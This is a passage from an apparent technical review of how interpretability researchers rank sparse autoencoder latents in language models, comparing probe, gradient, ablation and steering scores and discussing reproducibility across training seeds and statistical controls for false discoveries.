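Each score ranks a different feature first. A has the largest norm, although it has no effect on the output. B fires most often, C is the most selective, D has the highest gradient score and E has the largest ablation effect. E ranks only fourth on the gradient score because its contribution has levelled off by the time its activation reaches 5. Without E, the gradient and ablation rankings would be identical. The norm and ablation rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.1.

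Now suppose the researcher steers by adding 5 to one latent's activation at a time. On a token where all five latents are already active, D raises the output most, by 2.5, and E raises it by less than 0.001. On a token where none is active, E raises it by 4.0 and D still raises it by 2.5. Because E is inactive on 80% of tokens, it raises the output by 3.2 on average, more than D does, but it has almost no effect on tokens where it is already active.

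Two scores can also agree in one dictionary and conflict in another, as firing frequency and gradient scores did across Sarkar and Deka's 20 SAEs. The pooled rank correlation of 0.24 hides this difference. Raw gradient scores are also not comparable between layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the cutoff for a layer's top 2% of latents fell 20-fold from layer 1 to layer 23, so a single ranking across layers would favour latents from early layers.

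### Correlations and probe coefficients

Many studies rank latents by how well their activations predict an output or a behaviour, Y. For a single latent, the usual scores are the correlation r and the probe coefficient β:

r = cov(z, Y) / (sd(z) × sd(Y))

β = cov(z, Y) / var(z)

The covariance, cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, sd is the standard deviation, and var is its square. Rescaling a latent changes β but not r. β is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the data, so unlike r, it gives a prediction in the output's own units. Raising z by 1 should change Y by β. If Y is the presence or absence of a behaviour, β is the difference in mean activation between the two cases, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the activation's variance grows.

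If the five latents in the table fire independently, the probe's coefficients for them are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. E ranks first because the data include tokens where it is off and tokens where it is at 5, and the output differs by 4 between them. The probe therefore predicts the effect of removing E exactly, while the gradient captures almost none of it.

But suppose a sixth latent, F, fires at 5 whenever E does and contributes nothing, so removing it has no effect. F has the same correlation and coefficient as E. A probe trained on both latents at once cannot separate them either, because it can split the 0.8 between them in any proportion and make the same predictions.

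### What natural prompts leave open

Guo and colleagues prove that this problem affects every association score. Two prompts are enough to show it. Suppose they produce the activity (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the outputs 2 and 6. The model might be computing twice the first coordinate, twice the first plus 100 times the second, or twice the first minus 100 times the second. All three rules fit the data, so every correlation, rank test and probe gives the same result under each of them. Yet adding (0, 1) to the activity changes the output by 0, 100 or −100, depending on the rule.

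The span of the data is the set of directions that can be built from differences between the observed activity vectors. In general, if the average edit has any component outside that span, its effect could be any number and still fit every observation. A researcher can rule this out only by assuming something about the model that excludes the alternative rules that fit the same data. Limiting how quickly the model's slopes change is not enough, because the alternatives differ from the original by a linear function, which adds no curvature.

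In their experiments, Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. At least 99.9% of the magnitude of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of its group, mostly because the groups were small. None had more than eleven prompts, so none spanned more than ten dimensions, and a random direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions would also lie almost entirely outside that span. The theorem clearly applies to this design, but the 99.9% figure doesn't show that natural text never varies along the directions of the steering edits.

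### Why a probe and a gradient differ

With access to the model, a researcher can compute the missing slopes and use them to get an edit's average attribution. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual comes from curvature. A probe fits one straight line across prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt, so the two slopes differ when the relationship is curved.

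The omitted-variable term appears when other parts of the activity vary together with the latent. The probe's coefficient includes their influence, but the edit moves only the latent. In Guo and colleagues' two-coordinate example, both coordinates always have the same value on natural prompts, and the output equals the second. A probe on the first coordinate fits perfectly with slope 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the output by 1. In fact the output doesn't change, because the second coordinate hasn't moved. The same is true of latent F, which always fires with E. Feature splitting and absorption can produce such dependence in real dictionaries.

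The covariance between the edit and the gradient matters for ablation, where the size of the edit differs between prompts. If a latent is most active on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient underestimates its effect. Steering applies the same edit to every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

Guo and colleagues give one small example of each term. The exact effects in the last column follow from the output formulas.

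| Term | Activity on natural prompts | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two coordinates, always equal | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

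In the last row, the probe gives the exact effect of the removal, while the attribution is wrong by a factor of two. The identity measures a probe's distance from the first-order effect, which is not always its distance from the true effect. The probe succeeds here because ablation moves the model to a state that natural prompts already produce, which real ablations rarely do. In Guo and colleagues' data, ablation edits lay almost as far outside the observed span as steering edits did.

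### Predictions against measured effects

It therefore takes experiments to find out whether probes or gradients better predict the effects of real edits. Guo and colleagues tested both on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. To find candidate latents, they used 7,063 prompts and a discovery statistic called FDFI, which scores how much each latent's activation helps predict the output after adjusting for correlations between latents. They kept 1,755 other prompts for the tests.

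| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Ablations where the gradient gave the right sign | Ablations where the probe gave the right sign | Correlation of gradient prediction with ablation effect | Correlation of probe prediction with ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
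| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

For steering (first column), the probe coefficients were typically 20 to 35 times too large. Sampling noise does not explain this, because noise alone would have given median shares of 7% to 23%. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each at least about half as large as the coefficient, so neither curvature nor dependence between coordinates explains the gap by itself.

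The sign results overstate how bad probes are, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probes read only the last token, so they predict no change for latents that fire only earlier. Counting these predictions as wrong lowered the probes' sign accuracy, which was 17–35%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When Guo and colleagues instead fitted probes to averages over the whole prompt, nearly all the zero predictions disappeared, but the predictions still had the opposite sign from the attribution for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the type of average.

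In the two Gemma models, the gradient predictions had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured effects, so they were much more reliable for the direction of an ablation's effect than for its size.

Guo and colleagues also steered with the latents that had the largest probe coefficients. At very small strengths, the attribution had the right sign for all 380 latent-task pairs and was almost exactly the right size, while the coefficients were 130 to 400 times too large as predictions of the effect. But these edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the close match is less useful for steering a model than for confirming the calculus.

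### Choosing the best latent

A score can badly misestimate the sizes of latents' effects and still rank the latent with the largest effect first. Guo and colleagues tested this in 28 combinations of model and task, each with at least two candidate latents. They added and subtracted each latent's direction and found the one with the largest effect per unit of steering. The table shows how many times each score had ranked that latent first. Random choice would pick it in 3.3 of the 28 combinations on average.

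| Amount of steering | Attribution | Discovery statistic | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Twice the maximum | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At one maximum activation, attribution was clearly the best guide, and the other two scores did no better than chance. At five times the maximum, attribution had lost most of its advantage. Its prediction was off by more than half its own size for 65–74% of the candidates, compared with 4–24% at one maximum. The first token of the model's preferred answer also changed in 30–68% of cases, compared with 5–22% at one maximum. Attribution is therefore least reliable at the strengths where steering most often changes the model's answer.

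The choice of target also matters. When latents were ranked by total effect at five times their maximum activation, instead of by effect per unit, attribution was right in 10 combinations and the probe coefficient in 8. This rule makes larger edits to latents with high maximum activations, which evidently helps the coefficient.

Guo and colleagues then used each score to choose sets of up to ten latents per task, and zero-ablated each set on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect than the sets chosen by the difference in means in 24 combinations, and than those chosen by the discovery statistic in 23. But in Gemma-2-2B, the sets chosen by the discovery statistic had a larger effect on average than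 those chosen by attribution, by 0.21 standard deviations of the log-probability. Across all four models, the results varied too much between tasks to establish that attribution is better than the discovery statistic.

The design of the comparison also favours attribution. Attribution selected the latents with the largest predicted joint effect, so it chose latents with effects in the same direction. The other methods selected the top-ranked latents, whose effects can cancel each other.

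### A truth probe in Gemma-2-9B

Another kind of probe score doesn't use activations. It ranks latents by |w · d|, which measures how closely each latent's decoder direction d aligns with the weight vector w of a linear probe on the model's activity. *Decodability is Not Causality* used this score to rank 16,384 latents in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with a probe that separates true from false statements. It also ranked them by gradient, using the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents, and their rank correlation was 0.10.

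The researchers then ablated sets of 16 latents while the model answered factual questions under an instruction to lie.

| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
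| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The gradient ranking did no better than alignment, which seems to contradict Guo and colleagues. This is probably because the ranking used the gradient without multiplying it by the activation, so it could favour latents that never fire on these prompts. The most effective set came from a method that fits the probe's output using alignment and activation, without the model's gradient. The experiment is therefore better evidence against leaving out activations than against using probes. It did not test gradient times activation, which would have made the comparison fair.

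The results also complicate the idea that some latents affect the probe and others affect the model, because the most effective set of latents changed both more than any other set did.

Both rankings also used absolute values, so latents with opposite effects could rank next to each other. Of the 126 latents that were high on both rankings, ablating the top 96 flipped 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way and cancelled much of the effect.

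### Effects that change with the prompt

A latent's effect can also differ so much between prompts that no average describes it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in Gemma-2-2B's logits. Few latents changed the logits in one consistent direction. The changes more often fell within a few directions for latents linked to a city's country, and were mostly scattered for latents active in copying and rule-following tasks.

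A latent that helps to copy a word would probably have scattered effects, because the word changes with the prompt. Suppose such a latent adds 2 to the logit of the correct word on each of 100 prompts, and the correct word is different every time. Its average effect on any one of those words is 0.02, so a ranking based on a fixed word would place it near the bottom. A ranking by KL divergence, which doesn't depend on a fixed word, would place it much higher.

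### An audit with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so researchers cannot directly check whether a score identifies the right latent. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a synthetic model with 32 known features and 8 dimensions. The model learned to represent 22 of the features and dropped the 10 least important. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activity and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar decoder direction.

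Bal measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Bal ignored the sign and counted a feature as recovered if its match reached 0.90. To test each match, Bal presented 500 inputs that contained only that feature and recorded whether the latent fired.

Bal deliberately degraded an SAE by letting 13 latents fire at once, and 17 of its 22 matched latents never fired for their features. One of the 17 had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature, above the usual threshold of 0.90, so the feature counted as recovered. The abstract describes up to 77% of the features above that threshold as inert, but the 77% is 17 out of all 22 matches, most of which fell below the threshold.

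Bal later retrained both SAEs under stricter controls on randomness. This time 18 of the degraded SAE's matches passed the threshold, and 3 of those never fired. In a better SAE, with 4 latents active at once, all 22 matches passed, and the 2 that never fired had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998.

These near-perfect failures occurred because the synthetic model had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions along one line. One latent was the closest match for both features in a pair, but because a latent's activation cannot be negative, it fired for the first and never for the second. For the second feature, ablating the latent had no effect, but subtracting its direction worked very well as steering. For one such feature, subtracting the direction moved the intended output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. Ablation would therefore rank this latent last for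 that feature, while steering would rank it near the top.

Bal tested only the closest-matching latent for each feature. When the sign is ignored, a latent pointing the wrong way can score slightly higher than one pointing the right way, so another latent might still have fired for the silent feature. The audit is strong evidence against trusting unsigned similarity, but weaker evidence that the SAE had missed the feature.

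It is also small, with one training run per SAE in the final version. Bal tried the same procedure on a public GPT-2 dictionary, using 83 hand-written concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only 7 matches passed, and 1 of them never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate. One latent was the closest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

Sarkar and Deka ran a different check, using a synthetic model with 500 known features, 50 of which affected the output. They looked for those 50 directions among the latents they selected with their gradient score and found none, even when they accepted a cosine similarity as low as 0.3. The SAEs may have learned the features badly, so this may not be a flaw in the score. But a high gradient score did not guarantee that a latent pointed along a true feature.

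### How feature splitting moves a ranking

Suppose latent D from the first table splits into four latents in a wider dictionary, one for each kind of prompt, all with D's decoder direction. Most of the scores change even though the model is the same.

| Score | D | Each of its four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Frequency | 20% | 5% |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.4 | 0.1 |
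| Ablation effect | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Effect of adding 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When D splits into four equal parts, each part ranks joint first by entropy, whereas D ranked joint last. The steering effect stays the same because each part has the same direction as D. The other four scores fall to a quarter of D's. If D had split into five equal parts, each would have a gradient score of 0.08, and B would rank first on that score with 0.09.

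Splitting can distort ablation scores more when the parts fire together. Suppose two latents share E's direction, and each fires at 2.5 wherever E fired at 5. Removing either one leaves the other at 2.5, where 4·tanh(z) is 3.95. Each therefore has an ablation score of about 0.01, compared with 0.8 for E, although removing both would still lower the output by 0.8 on average.

Splitting a concept across several latents is a bigger problem with a fixed cutoff, because all the parts can fall below it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests splitting as a reason why fewer latents passed its cutoffs in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B. The study scores latents from the model's weights, partly by how strongly their decoder directions drive attention. The Llama dictionary had 32,768 latents, twice as many as the Gemma dictionary. If the extra width splits a concept, each part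 drives attention less strongly and is less likely to pass. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Sarkar and Deka give a similar explanation for a dip in their counts of influential latents, but it is also uncertain because they had not saved the decoder directions. They could look for latents with similar gradient scores, but not for latents that pointed the same way.

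Whether a concept splits or survives depends on how it occurs with other concepts. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), an SAE learns a feature stably when switching that feature off does not change the range of values the others can take. A general feature and a special case of it violate this condition. For example, the word "short" starts with "S", so switching off "starts with S" also rules out "short".

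Absorption can make rankings disagree, as with the latent for "short" in Gemma-2-2B. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), ablating that latent on "short" lowered the logit of the correct letter, relative to the incorrect letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. But its average score over ordinary text would be tiny because "short" is rare, and the general "starts with S" latent would probably rank above it.

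Wider dictionaries may also contain less reliable latents. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines sensitivity, which is how consistently a latent fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, average sensitivity was lower at larger widths, even after adjusting for how often latents fire. At a given width, sensitivity was higher when more latents could be active at once. When a latent fails to fire on some of the text that matches its description, its norm, frequency, and average gradient and ablation scores all fall, even if the model uses the concept just as much.

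## Would the same features rank highest in a second run?

Training a second dictionary from another seed changes which latents exist, so a top-ranked latent may have no counterpart in the new one. Even within one dictionary, a new sample of prompts can change the ranking, because some latents score well by chance.

### Matching latents between dictionaries

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so researchers match them across runs by direction. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, trained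 on the same text in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Many unmatched latents still had good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. That description predicted the latent's activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but the cosine similarity between the latent and its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

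Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 dictionaries for layer 7 of GPT-2 using a simpler matching rule. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if at least one decoder direction in that run's dictionary had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

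To see which group mattered more, they removed random stable latents and four times as many random unstable ones. The unstable latents fired less often, at 0.18% on average compared with 0.44% for stable latents, but their larger number more than made up for this. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. One might therefore expect the most important latents to be the most reproducible.

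### The latents with the largest ablation effects

Delisle and Tan found that, in some models, most of the top-ranked latents do not reappear when the dictionary is trained from a different seed. They trained TopK dictionaries from several seeds on the middle layer of ten models, ranked the latents by zero-ablation effect and looked for each of the top 50 in dictionaries from other seeds. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models (160M, 1.4B and 6.9B), an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 for a random 50.

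The two studies are compatible because the problem affects only a small group of latents. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive rank correlation between importance and reproducibility in every model, ranging from 0.11 to 0.19. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 latents had a match, but 60% of the top 300 did, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. Random samples like those of Gerasimov and colleagues would contain few of the problematic latents, whereas researchers who inspect only the top of an ablation ranking would see mostly those.

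The dictionaries were small and trained on little text. Those for GPT-2 had 3,072 latents and were trained on five million tokens, compared with 16,384 latents and a billion tokens in the other study. More training might raise the match rates, but Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8% of latents unstable after ten billion tokens.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates of the model's activity on a few tokens. These values help create attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the model's attention. Only 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens had unusually large activity, but variance depends on squared size, so about 97% of the variance in the model's activity lay along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was 99.9%.

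A TopK dictionary can reconstruct this direction in many equally good ways. Suppose the activity on one token is (6, 0, 0). One run might reconstruct it as (3, 4, 0) + (3, −4, 0), and another as (3, 0, 4) + (3, 0, −4). Both reconstructions are exact, but the cosine between any latent in the first run and any latent in the second is only 0.36, so no latents match across the runs. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, removing either latent in a pair breaks the cancellation and leaves a large component that was not in the model's activity.

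Delisle and Tan use "tiles" to mean latents that jointly rebuild the dominant direction. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of these tiles had a match in another seed. On GPT-2 tokens with unusually large activity, latents partly aligned with the dominant direction took up about 63 of the 64 available places. These latents also made up about 94% of the top 50 by ablation effect. Their large effects seem to come mostly from broken cancellation, judging by the removal experiment described earlier.

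If this explanation is right, a penalty on the sum of activations should make the top features more consistent between runs. In the example, a single latent pointing along (1, 0, 0) would need an activation of 6, while the two tiles need 5 each, or 10 in total. TopK training does not penalize the larger total. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind to GPT-2's dictionaries, the match rate for the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

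However, the penalty did not work quite as the example suggests. Partly aligned latents still made up 73% of the top 50, and their number in the dictionary rose from 65 to about 1,300. The runs mostly converged on the same partly aligned latents instead of settling on a single one.

### Changing the score does not help

Mean-ablation and gradient scores have the same problem. The table shows the percentage of latents with a match in another seed, first for the whole dictionary and then for the top 50 by each score.

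| Model | Whole dictionary | Zero-ablation | Mean-ablation | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
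| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 45.5 | 34.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 16.0 | 31.0 |

The integrated-gradients figures for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B are less certain because some of those runs failed a numerical accuracy check.

The two Gemma models look unaffected when latents are ranked by ablation, but not when they are ranked by gradients. In Gemma-2-9B, 92% of the top 50 latents by zero-ablation had a match, but only 16% of the top 50 by gradient times activation did. Agreement between two ablation methods is therefore a poor test of whether a model has the problem.

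### Removing the direction before training

In their main remedy, which they call bypass, Delisle and Tan subtract each token's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output. The model still receives the large signal it uses for attention sinks, but the latents no longer have to reconstruct it.

In the models where the top 50 features by zero-ablation had matched less often than the dictionary as a whole, bypass raised those features' match rate from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction error outside the dominant direction fell in every model tested, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the others. Bypass also raised the gradient match rates, but in Gemma-2-9B only 46.5% of the top 50 by gradient times activation had a match, still below the rate for the whole dictionary.

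Researchers with an existing dictionary can instead drop partly aligned latents from the ranking. This excluded 0.7–3.9% of active latents and gave match rates of 77.5–96%. The remaining latents have much smaller individual effects. In GPT-2, ablating one of the top 50 raised loss by an average of 0.013 nats, compared with 0.097 before the exclusion.

In GPT-2, leaving the first position out of the ranking raised the match rate from 5.5% to 70%, another case where the choice of tokens changes an ablation result. Excluding that position cut the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so dropping the first token doesn't work for every model.

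The problem also depends on the layer and the type of SAE. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction accounted for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 features had a match without any correction. In ReLU SAEs that penalize the sum of activations, the rate was 95–100% in all eight models tested.

Public dictionaries may be less exposed if their training normalizes the activity or excludes extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan compared total reconstruction error with the error outside the dominant direction, each as a share of the corresponding variance. The two shares were almost equal in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the share outside the direction was typically about twice the total share. This comparison shows whether the dominant direction hides reconstruction error, but Delisle and Tan did not rank the latents in these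 dictionaries, so we can't tell from it whether the top-ranked latents would reappear in a second run.

### Latents just below the cutoff

A latent can also seem to disappear between runs because it falls slightly below the threshold for firing. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two latents per token, and three latents have encoder scores (their values before selection) of 9, 4.1 and 4.0. Their activations are 9, 4.1 and 0. If an edit at an earlier layer lowers the 4.1 to 3.9, the activations become 9, 0 and 4.0, so a change of 0.2 in one score switches one latent off and another on.

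Attribution graphs use gradients to estimate how latents at one layer affect latents at the next. They usually miss these switches because they track only the latents that were already active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often the switches occur in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Zeroing one latent changed which latents fired at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activations.

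Li also trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M from six seeds and rewrote the graph from one seed as combinations of another seed's latents. This recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared size, when every latent in the other dictionary could contribute, but 47% when only the latents that fired could. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered only 11%. A latent missing from the second graph may therefore exist in the second dictionary but fall just below the cutoff on that token, in which case any score that multiplies by the activation would give it zero.

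Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to all the encoder scores and then selects the top k again. On one pair of Pythia-70M dictionaries, this cut the median relative error in the predicted activations from 0.74 to 0.12. But when Li put the predicted activations back into the model, the margin graph was worse at predicting how an edit would change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Its average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Li explains that when features enter or leave the top k, the reconstruction changes more than the model's activity does, and the reconstruction error shifts to cancel the excess. Some of the switching therefore comes from the SAE's selection rule and has little effect on the model.

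### Latents that score well by chance

Suppose a researcher tests each of 16,384 latents for a link with some behaviour at the 5% significance level. Even if none of them is linked to it, about 819 will pass. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes two kinds of correction. The stricter kind limits the chance of even one false positive. The Bonferroni method, for example, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a latent would need a p-value below about 0.000003 to pass.

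The other kind limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected latents. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the latents by p-value, smallest first, and keeps the longest list whose last p-value is at or below a cutoff that grows with the list's length. With a 10% target, a list of 200 latents qualifies if the 200th p-value is at most 0.1 × 200/16,384, or about 0.0012. Among 16,384 unrelated latents, about 20 would have p-values that low by chance, which is 10% of 200. The standard method assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. Latents often depend on each other in more complicated ways, so a stricter version that allows any dependence is safer.

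Even after correction, the selected latents' effects tend to be overestimated, because some latents passed partly by chance. Measuring the effects again on held-out prompts avoids this bias, provided nobody used those prompts to choose the latents. It does not remove confounders present in both samples, such as text length.

Neither safeguard shows that changing a latent will change the output. Guo and colleagues selected latents using the Benjamini–Hochberg method within each task. The top-ranked latent in their "Turkish" example therefore passed this correction, but it barely affected the answer.

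### Knockoffs for latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls false discoveries by comparing each latent with an artificial copy called a knockoff. Knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real latents but add no information about the behaviour.

Enkhbayar recorded the activations of 32,768 latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. After generating a knockoff for each, Enkhbayar trained one classifier on all 1,024 variables and computed

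W_i = |weight on latent i| − |weight on its knockoff|

If a latent adds no information about sentiment beyond what the other latents provide, the classifier is as likely to favour the knockoff as the latent, so W_i is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive values arose by chance. For a 10% target, the method chooses the smallest cutoff t for which

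(1 + number of latents with W_i ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W_i ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents had values of −0.158 or lower, because 12 would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

The guarantee limits only the average share of false discoveries over repeated runs, not the share among these 129 latents, and a run with different random knockoffs could select different latents. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that closely imitate the real activations. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but latent activations are never negative and are usually zero.

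A latent can carry relevant signal and still fail the test, because the sample is too small or because another latent carries the same information. The test results therefore don't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 latents carry no relevant signal. The initial filter also excluded over 98% of the dictionary, including any rare latent closely tied to sentiment. As Enkhbayar acknowledges, the method detects association, not causation.

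### Matched random controls

Ablating almost any group of frequent, strongly active latents changes a model's output somewhat, so a fair test compares the chosen latents with random ones that fire about as often and as strongly.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used this control on Llama-3.3-70B. When they steered the model toward an irrelevant topic, it sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. They found 26 latents whose activations differed depending on whether the same answer was paired with the right prompt or the wrong one. Ablating all 26 lowered the share of responses with successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%.

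They then drew three random sets of 26 latents, matched on firing frequency and average activation, and ablated them on the same prompts with the same random seeds. With these latents ablated, the rate was 4.2%, which they could not distinguish from the original 3.8%. The drop was therefore probably not a general effect of removing active latents, although three sets are too few to show how much the result varies between random sets.

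The researchers had found and tested the latents on the same 38 prompts, so they repeated the ablation on 20 new prompts from other subjects. Self-correction occurred in 5.0% of responses without ablation, and ablation reduced that rate by 30–45%. The effect held in both tests, but the latents' role remains unclear. Some fired more on irrelevant answers and others on relevant ones, and ablating either group alone reduced self-correction by a similar amount.

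### When a stable ranking is wrong

Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not bias. In the hypothetical dictionary of five latents from the previous section, the norm score would rank latent A first in every large sample, although A has no effect on the output. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, found this pattern among neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Ranking the neurons by mean activation gave almost the same order with 8 text samples as with 128 (rank correlation 0.994), but removing the 30% ranked lowest destroyed the model's ability to predict text.

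Delisle and Tan tested whether their more reproducible rankings were also more useful. They chose up to five latents from each top 50 and replaced their activations with values from a sentence whose subject had changed between singular and plural. An edit counted as a success if the model switched between "is" and "are", but did not switch when the values came from a sentence where only another noun had changed. With the original rankings, no edit succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the partly aligned latents, the success rates were 9%, 32% and 4%. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was about 65% with either ranking.

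Pythia-160M is the exception. Excluding the partly aligned latents made its top 50 much more reproducible, raising the match rate from 13% to 87%, but the success rate on this task stayed at zero.

Stability is still a useful check because good explanations can be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many interpretability methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that automatic explanations could score highly, but few latents reappeared across seeds.

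An unstable latent can also reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable latents spanned similar subspaces in different runs, but the individual directions differed. They reproduced this in a synthetic dataset where 20 of the 100 known features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but the latents within it reappeared in only about 25% of runs. The other features reappeared almost every time. For latents like these, researchers may get more reproducible results by ranking and ablating the group as a whole.

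## Which scores find features that steer a model well?

A ranking can be stable across training runs without helping researchers change what a model writes. To steer toward a concept, researchers usually read short descriptions of the texts that activate each latent and pick a latent whose description fits. Several studies since 2025 have proposed scores intended to make better choices. Most report improvements, though some of these come from how the studies measured success rather than from better latents.

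### Input scores and output scores

The logit lens turns a vector from inside a model into a ranked list of tokens. A model normally computes its logits by normalizing the activity of its last layer and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two steps to a vector from an earlier layer and skips every layer in between. For a latent with decoder direction d_i, the calculation is

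token scores = W_U · normalize(d_i)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the latent would promote if its contribution reached the end of the model unchanged.

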